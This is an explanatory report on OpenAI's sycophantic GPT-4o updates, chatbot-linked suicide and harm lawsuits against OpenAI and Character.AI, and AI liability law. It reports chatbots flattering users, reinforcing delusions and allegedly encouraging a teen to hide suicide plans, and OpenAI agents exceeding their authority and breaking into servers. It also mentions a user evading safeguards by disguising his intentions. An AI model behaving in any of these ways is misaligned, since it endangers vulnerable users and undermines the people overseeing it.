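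The rollback restored the late-March version, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI withdrew within days the update that had embarrassed it, but the March version, which was also sycophantic, though less so, remained the default until August.

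OpenAI also had earlier warnings. A researcher described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that its technology sometimes answered questions about suicide and eating disorders with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

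In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This gave OpenAI a reason to be wary of treating daily return visits as good news, although it doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these users, because unhappy people may use it more. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people return to products they find useful. That is often true, but people may also return because they find it hard to stop, and return rates alone can't distinguish between these reasons.

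### Withdrawn and brought back, August 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. By then there were public reports of psychotic episodes among users, and that month the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company. The Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

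Many users disliked the change and said that GPT-5 was cold or that they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because customers demanded it, although the safety evidence favoured leaving it switched off. There is a reasonable case for letting adults choose, and some used the model only for creative work. But a subscription fee does little to protect vulnerable people, since the users most attached to GPT-4o had the strongest reason to pay for it.

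In September, OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its more careful reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). This safeguard protected users only when the software detected their distress.

Commercial pressure grew that autumn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He circulated goals that included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults.

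### How many users were in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave the company's first public estimates of how many users might be in trouble. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

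The Decoder uses a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is 560,000. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the numbers would overstate the total.

The true figures could be quite different. If OpenAI's detection software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, and it also misses some people who are in danger. The estimate also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have had suicidal thoughts without it and some may have got help because of it. But it shows that even a rare kind of bad reply could reach a great many people at a dangerous moment.

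In the same post, OpenAI reported on an October update to GPT-5. In a set of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the exact size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. In OpenAI's automated tests on hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 92% of the updated model's replies met the company's standard, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5 had needed the update. OpenAI picked these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use would have been much lower.

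### Retirement, February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that newer models offered similar warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still have been hundreds of thousands of people, and only subscribers could choose the model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that gives another reason for the retirement. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer ones. The Journal also reported that GPT-4o had helped to greatly increase daily users in 2024 and 2025. By January 2026 most of those users had moved to newer models, so OpenAI risked losing few customers by making the safer decision. We can therefore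 infer little from the retirement about what OpenAI would do if the safer decision meant losing many customers.

Retiring GPT-4o also carried risks. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026) reports that Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, started crying when he heard the model would be retired. A former family therapist who was attached to the model feared that losing it could lead some users to kill themselves. But a support group called the Human Line Project had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o.

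OpenAI still let other businesses use the model through its API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A business that has tested its product with one model has good reason to keep using it. But if OpenAI found GPT-4o hard to control in its own app, a small company selling chatbot companions would probably find it harder.

### Whether the changes held

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models.

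Later models seem to behave better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, cites two studies from outside OpenAI. Researchers including a team at King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI reports that newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. At 99%, a conversation with 100 replies would still contain one failure on average.

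It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise about launch decisions, because a company can improve its models and still overrule its testers when a deadline is close. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a product because of how it behaves, although the concern in that case was an agent exceeding its authority.

The commercial pressure also continued. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red", OpenAI's highest level of internal urgency, because rivals were catching up. Jacobs (2025), in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, reports that his priorities included making ChatGPT feel more personal and refuse fewer requests. According to the Journal article that ziyunli quotes, his memo also referred to user signals like those OpenAI had used to train GPT-4o.

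## Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies, blaming its chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with characters played by a language model. Garcia sued before the parents who, in August 2025, blamed OpenAI's chatbot for their child's death. In her case, an American judge had an early chance to decide how product law and free speech law apply to a chatbot.

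### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia also sued, asked the court to dismiss the case before hearing evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida therefore relied on Garcia's account in her ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) and made no findings of fact.

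According to that account, Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Shortly before he died in February 2024, the character he was most attached to asked him to "come home" to her.

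Garcia wanted to use strict product liability, which in Florida applies only to products, and Character Technologies argued that it provided a service. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and Conway cited rulings to that effect on the content of video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. But in 2022 a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product. Someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver, so the complaint was about how the app worked, not any idea in it.

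Conway likewise allowed Garcia to use product liability law for her complaints about the app's design, but not for the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to block indecent content, and had its characters imitate human habits like stammering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

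This line is clear enough for an age check, which is ordinary software, but much less clear for the stammering, which is both a design choice and part of the text. Because training shapes what a model writes, a lawyer can rephrase almost any objection to a chatbot's words as an objection to its design, a problem that a trial would have had to address.

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. A chatbot has no rights, so they relied on the users' right to receive what it writes. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could argue on its users' behalf, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller do for young men whom Oklahoma stopped from buying beer.

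But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway replied that the resemblance was not enough, and that the company had to explain what made those things expressive and why a model's output was expressive in the same way. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the output was speech.

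Conway did not rule that the output isn't speech, and the company could have raised the argument again later. FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some merit, since a fantasy scene on Character.AI reads much like fiction and its readers value it for similar reasons. But it was fair for Conway to expect the company to make that argument, and she found that it had mostly just listed analogies.

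The company also said it owed Sewell no duty of care, because the law does not usually hold anyone responsible for the suicide of a person who was not in their custody or under their control. Conway accepted that nobody at the company had custody of Sewell, but she relied on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take precautions. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. She let Garcia's claims for failure to warn and for deceptive practices go ahead, the second because some characters insisted that they were real people.

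### How Google stayed in the case

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built an earlier chatbot model at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start Character Technologies. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and hired both founders back.

Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. A component maker can be liable if it plays a substantial part in integrating its component into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Conway said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and then supplied specialised computing that the app could not exist without.

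Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required her to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. As evidence, she cited the fact that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of such models. She also had to show that Google gave substantial help. The Supreme Court had earlier rejected a claim that Twitter aided Islamic State by giving it the same service as everyone else, but Conway distinguished that case because Google had tailored its services to one customer's needs.

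Google told Reuters that it and Character.AI are "entirely separate" and that it did not design or manage any part of the app, according to Futurism. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that Character.AI came out of Google and then partly returned to it, which makes Google's account hard to accept in full. This history does not establish whether Google's own component caused the harm, and Garcia never had to prove that at a trial.

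Google's presence in the case also mattered because Google can pay a large judgment, while a start-up may not be able to. The ruling poses only a limited risk to other cloud companies, because few of them also invented the model that their customer sells.

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not disclose, so other developers learn little about what a similar death might cost them. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, because a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Other judges can find her reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

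### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died on 11 April 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI*, the amended complaint that his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC filed in San Francisco, says he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it by March 2025. He told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. The complaint alleges that the chatbot discussed methods with him, urged him to hide signs of his plans from his family, and offered to draft a farewell note.

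The parents are suing OpenAI, Sam Altman personally, and employees and investors whom they have not yet identified. They make seven claims.

| Claim | What the family must show | Main facts alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect (strict liability) | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | OpenAI dropped a rule that made ChatGPT refuse self-harm content, gave it conflicting instructions, and added features that fostered dependence |
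| Failure to warn (strict liability) | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew about or could have known about | Nobody told Adam or his parents that users could become dependent or that safeguards could weaken in long conversations |
| Negligent design | OpenAI owed users reasonable care and fell short | OpenAI cut months of testing to a week, overruled safety staff, and neither checked ages nor ended dangerous conversations |
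| Negligent failure to warn | A careful company would have warned users and parents | OpenAI's monitoring detected the danger, and Altman had acknowledged that teenagers used ChatGPT as a therapist |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | ChatGPT encouraged a suicide and acted as an unlicensed therapist while Adam paid for a subscription |
| Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongdoing caused the death | The parents lost their son's love, company and support |
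| Survival action | Adam could have sued if he had lived | He suffered before his death, and OpenAI consciously disregarded the risk |

The family also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically, verify users' ages, and delete models that it trained on minors' conversations without proper safeguards.

Much of the design claim depends on OpenAI's rule on refusing self-harm requests. According to the complaint, the company's July 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to decline requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI instead told the model to give users who made such requests space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to take extra care in risky situations, though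 ChatGPT still refused to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics.

The comparison with song lyrics is effective because it gives the family a specific alternative design, the flat refusal. OpenAI had used flat refusals for self-harm before and still used them elsewhere, so it can hardly argue that they were impossible, though it can argue that they would have been worse. The instructions quoted in the complaint also told ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to offer crisis resources, and there is a serious argument that refusing to talk to a suicidal person leaves him more alone. The family points to an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and directing the person to a helpline, which it could do without refusing to talk.

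The complaint also gives two different dates for the rule's removal, May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. If OpenAI dropped the rule in May 2024, Adam was never a regular user while it applied. If it did so in February 2025, the family could connect the change to the rise in his use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. OpenAI could answer that his use rose because his condition was getting worse.

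To show what OpenAI knew, the family relies partly on the company's own publications. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in tests that asked a single question, but 73.5% in longer conversations. On the day the family first sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. But the lower score and the post both date from August 2025, and the family has to show what OpenAI knew or should have known before April.

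### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, including from crisis resources and people he trusted (Insurance Journal, 2025).

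OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and deliberately worked around its safeguards by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes a passage from the filing about OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing".

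The argument from the usage policies is the weakest of these. A rule against misusing a product in some way is good evidence that its maker foresaw that misuse, and product liability generally covers foreseeable misuse. The policies are also part of a contract, and courts are reluctant to hold minors to contracts, which is why Garcia disowned any contract her son had made with Character Technologies.

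OpenAI's claim that Adam got around the safeguards is stronger. If he repeatedly gave a false reason for his questions, the company can argue that its safeguards worked until he defeated them, and a California jury can reduce damages for the victim's share of the fault. But the complaint says that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the logs often contain no warning. Nobody can tell which side is describing the conversations fairly without reading them in full.

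Both sides can use the help messages as evidence. The messages show that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that it often worked. They also suggest that the software detected a possible emergency more than 100 times while the conversations continued. A jury might ask what a careful company should do after even ten such messages.

### What is hardest to prove

Claimants in negligence must prove harm, which is beyond dispute in these cases. They also seem able to prove a duty of care, since Conway accepted one in Florida and a company that measures suicidal conversations among its users can't easily call such conversations unforeseeable.

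Proving that the design was defective or careless is harder. Every safeguard involves a threshold, and a lawyer who knows how one conversation ended will want the threshold that would have stopped it. If ChatGPT had ended conversations only when its software was more than 90% confident, it would have stopped Adam 23 times. A lower threshold would have stopped him far more often, but it would also have cut off many people who were in no danger or were getting some comfort from ChatGPT. The family's case is strongest where OpenAI could have acted without that trade-off, for example by having a person review an account with hundreds of flags.

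Causation is probably the hardest thing for families to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people die after similar conversations and that a safeguard ending those conversations would have saved 30 of them. Each family can show only a 30% chance that the safeguard would have saved its relative. Civil claimants normally have to prove causation is more likely than not, so all 100 families could lose, even though 30 people died for lack of the safeguard. If the safeguard would have saved 60 people, all 100 families could win.

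The complaint quotes Altman's estimate, from a 2025 interview, that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. Neither this estimate nor OpenAI's own weekly figures show how many deaths ChatGPT caused.

Families have a written record of nearly everything the chatbot told the person and when, an advantage that is rare in suicide cases. If a teenager mentions doubts and the next reply argues against them, a jury can read both. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts does not rule out causation, because under California law the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one. The evidence also helps the family argue that the company owed him a duty of care, because it shows there was reason for OpenAI's software to treat him as vulnerable.

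Some families argue negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of carelessness. Four of the early San Francisco cases cite a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The word "deliberately" is a serious obstacle because no employee wrote the messages, and a model's output is not obviously anyone's deliberate act.

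### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create.

A developer could argue that Section 230 protects it because its model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to what the user typed. This argument might work when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but it poorly describes a reply that the model composed for one boy about his own family. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) considers the defence highly unlikely to succeed, partly because claimants now challenge design features rather than individual messages, an approach that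 has already worked in lawsuits over social media addiction. *Garcia* gives little guidance on the defence because Conway did not rule on Section 230.

The two defences are also hard to combine, because Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's words, while the most familiar free-speech defence protects the company's own expression. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. Character Technologies avoided this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, and OpenAI could do the same.

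Even if courts decide that a chatbot's output is speech, developers would not automatically win. The law already punishes some speech, such as fraud, and a court might treat failing to check ages or hiding a danger as conduct rather than speech. But a free-speech ruling would make it much harder for plaintiffs to win a case based mainly on what the chatbot wrote. Courts have good reason to be cautious, because a rule that awarded damages whenever a conversation about death preceded a suicide would push developers to block conversations about novels, history and ordinary grief.

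OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. National Law Review notes that the company's filings call it a "software based service". If a court agreed, the strict liability claims would fail, but the families could continue with their negligence claims, because negligence applies to services as well as products. National Law Review overstates this a little when it says that such a ruling would decide the matter.

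### From one case to dozens

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. Lawyers asked in November 2025 to bring the California cases together, and Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for 12 of them in February 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). He paused the cases until a trial judge took over. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), one judge handles the questions common to all the cases, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. The lawyers' request described eight cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

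At a July hearing, lawyers for the families said that about two dozen lawsuits could soon become 50 or more, as Swift reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant, and the litigation could last for years. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. One of them is the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

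One group of lawsuits involves a victim who was not using ChatGPT. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state case.

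Seeborg refused in April 2026. He said that whether GPT-4o's design caused Adams's death was a different question from whether it caused her son's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that he thought the state case might well not resolve the federal one. He decided only that both cases could continue, not whether OpenAI was liable. But the distinction between the two deaths matters for bystanders such as Adams. She agreed to no terms of use, ignored no warnings and evaded no safeguards, so several of OpenAI's defences against the Raine family would not work against her estate. OpenAI would have to rely more on her son's responsibility for killing her.

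### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over these harms. WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company and Altman of negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability violations. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI had "chosen profit over public safety".

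Uthmeier's allegations extend beyond suicide to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Police say the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and where on campus to attack. A victim's family had sued earlier, and OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged him. Uthmeier also opened a criminal investigation. His complaint also alleges that ChatGPT is addictive, collects children's data without proper parental oversight and makes dangerous errors that OpenAI plays down, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and age-detection tools, as ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it’s downplaying safety issues* reports.

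A state has some advantages over a grieving family in court. It can ask a judge to stop a deceptive practice without proving that it caused a particular death, and it has less reason to accept a private settlement. It may also have political motives. Florida's governor wanted a law requiring AI companies to give parents more control. The state senate passed the bill, but the lower house resisted. Uthmeier is asking a judge for some of what the legislature did not pass.

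On 28 September Uthmeier went much further and requested a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Uthmeier said that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). He cited incidents in which the company's AI agents had broken into other organisations' servers and government websites (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

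Those incidents are a reason to worry about OpenAI's next models, but they are hard to connect to this lawsuit. As Rohrer notes in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026), the request is part of the case that Florida filed in June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A judge normally grants a temporary injunction only to prevent serious harm that a later award of money could not repair, and only if the claim behind it is likely to succeed. Keeping minors off ChatGPT in Florida follows fairly directly from a claim that ChatGPT endangers them, but stopping a company in California from training new models goes much further. A state judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough and which third party should supply them, without a Florida statute that settles either question.

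## When another business deploys the model: who pays

OpenAI ran the chatbot that Adam Raine used, but many businesses build a developer's model into their own products. When such a product hurts somebody, who pays depends on the law and the companies' contracts.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. It said that deployers often have less power and money and are badly placed to spot risks, and that responsibility for preventing harm should lie with whoever is best able to prevent it.

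### The evidence and the government's silence

On 17 December 2025, the barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that deployers should not bear risks that arose upstream and that nobody had properly explained to them (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025, a transcript that the witnesses had not had a chance to correct). She was also worried about the American insurers that want to exclude AI claims. If a developer can't insure a risk and passes it to a public body by contract, the taxpayer pays.

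Ellen Lefley of the law reform charity JUSTICE compared AI to knives. British law bans the manufacture of some knives, forbids selling others to certain people, and punishes anyone who carries one without good reason. Each person in the chain has a separate duty, so a shop can't excuse an illegal sale by blaming the factory. Lord Murray, a committee member, pointed out that spreading liability along the chain could lead to "very complex causation arguments".

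This is informed opinion from two lawyers, neither of whom offered a survey of contracts or a count of deployers that had paid for a developer's mistake. The committee's claim about regulation is easier to check. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), UK laws affect AI mainly when somebody deploys it, and regulators have no power to test a model before release or to block it.

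The committee wants a law requiring every company in the chain to take steps to prevent harm, with heavier duties for greater risks. It thinks the EU's AI Act could be a useful starting point, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. But these duties apply before an accident, so Parliament would still have to decide who compensates the victim.

The government's reply was due by 14 November, according to *AI & Human Rights*, an article for the law firm Brabners (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026). The campaign group Privacy International reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments" (*PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*), which could mean that ministers promised nothing or that they did not reply at all.

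The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes guidance on English law, sees less need for change. In July 2026 it concluded that existing law could resolve most disputes over AI harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. In the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the taskforce's view, companies will mostly allocate liability by contract, and negligence will usually apply where there is no contract. The guidance does not bind the courts, and it does little to address the committee's complaint because the developer usually writes the contract.

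### How contracts pass the cost on

AI suppliers typically disclaim liability for errors, and businesses accept the risk by deploying the product, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms followed this pattern in 2025, though companies often revise such terms and large customers can negotiate their own.

Both developers sold their services "as is", without promising that the output would be correct, and made the customer responsible for checking that it suited the purpose. Both capped most damages at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. A business that had spent $50,000 in that time could therefore recover at most $50,000 for most kinds of loss, however large.

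An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs and damages. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend paying customers against claims that the service infringed copyright or other intellectual property, but neither made a similar general promise for injuries. OpenAI's customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from their own applications. Anthropic's customers had a narrower duty, which mainly covered what they put into the model and uses that broke Anthropic's rules.

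The developers also restricted what customers could do. OpenAI prohibited tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, and Anthropic required a qualified professional to review certain high-risk uses in healthcare. These rules can prevent injuries, and they also help the developer in court because a customer that skips the review has broken the contract.

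There is a reasonable case for caps. A developer that earns a fraction of a cent on a reply cannot charge enough to cover the risks of every possible use, while the customer knows whether it is using the model for birthday cards or drug instructions. But a cap this low gives the developer little financial reason to care about injuries to its customers' customers. The contract doesn't bind those people, so they can still sue the developer if the law gives them a claim.

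### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page explaining that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt followed the chatbot's advice, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

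In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on. The tribunal understood Air Canada to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one page of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

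This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal did not say what kind of software the chatbot used, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the reasoning fits language models well, and the UK taskforce also thinks that a business cannot escape responsibility by blaming its chatbot.

Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the software. The tribunal did not need to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier. This is convenient for customers, but it means a ruling against a deployer may cost the developer nothing.

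### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, but an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

Software counts as a product under the Directive, including software used over the internet. But in England, strict product liability applies only when the AI is part of a physical product, according to *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the taskforce's statement.

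If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker. A language model inside another company's software can be such a component. Megan Garcia made a similar argument against Google under Florida law, but here the rule is written into the legislation.

The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to get evidence. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Such rules could include duties under the AI Act.

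When the technology is so complicated that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The company then has to disprove it. Companies also remain liable for defects in updates they control, and they cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt. It also does not cover discrimination, one of the Joint Committee's main concerns.

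### One dosing error under two sets of rules

Suppose a clinic in Dublin uses software to write take-home instructions for patients. A small software company built it on an American developer's model. A patient with arthritis should take the drug methotrexate once a week, but the software writes "once a day" and a busy nurse doesn't notice. The patient takes the drug daily, which damages her bone marrow and causes €2 million in losses.

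The clinic pays the software company €40,000 a year, and the software company pays the developer €60,000 a year. Each contract caps damages at one year's fees.

Without the Directive, the patient would probably sue the clinic for negligence, because the nurse should have checked the instructions. If she wins, the clinic or its insurer pays €2 million. The clinic can recover at most €40,000 of that from the software company, so the clinic or its insurer bears at least 98% of the cost. The software company can try to recover the €40,000 from the developer, but may get nothing because the developer sold the model "as is".

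The patient could also sue the developer for negligence, but she would have to prove carelessness inside a company whose records she has never seen. If she succeeded, an indemnity like OpenAI's would let the developer demand the €2 million from the software company. Such indemnities usually fall outside the cap, so the software company may owe the developer more than 30 times the €60,000 maximum it can recover from the developer.

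Under the Directive, the patient can claim the full €2 million from the software company. Writing "once a day" for a weekly drug looks like an obvious malfunction in software designed to write such instructions. She can also claim the full amount from the model's developer if she shows that a defect in the model made the software defective.

The claim against the developer is harder. The developer could say that nobody can expect a general-purpose model to get every sentence right, and that the software company should have compared each instruction with the prescription. The Directive also gives component makers a defence if the design of the finished product caused the defect. The outcome could depend on whether the logs show that the software company gave the model the correct prescription. If they do, and the developer's own tests had revealed this kind of error, the patient has a good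 argument. Her argument is poor if the company left the dose out of its request.

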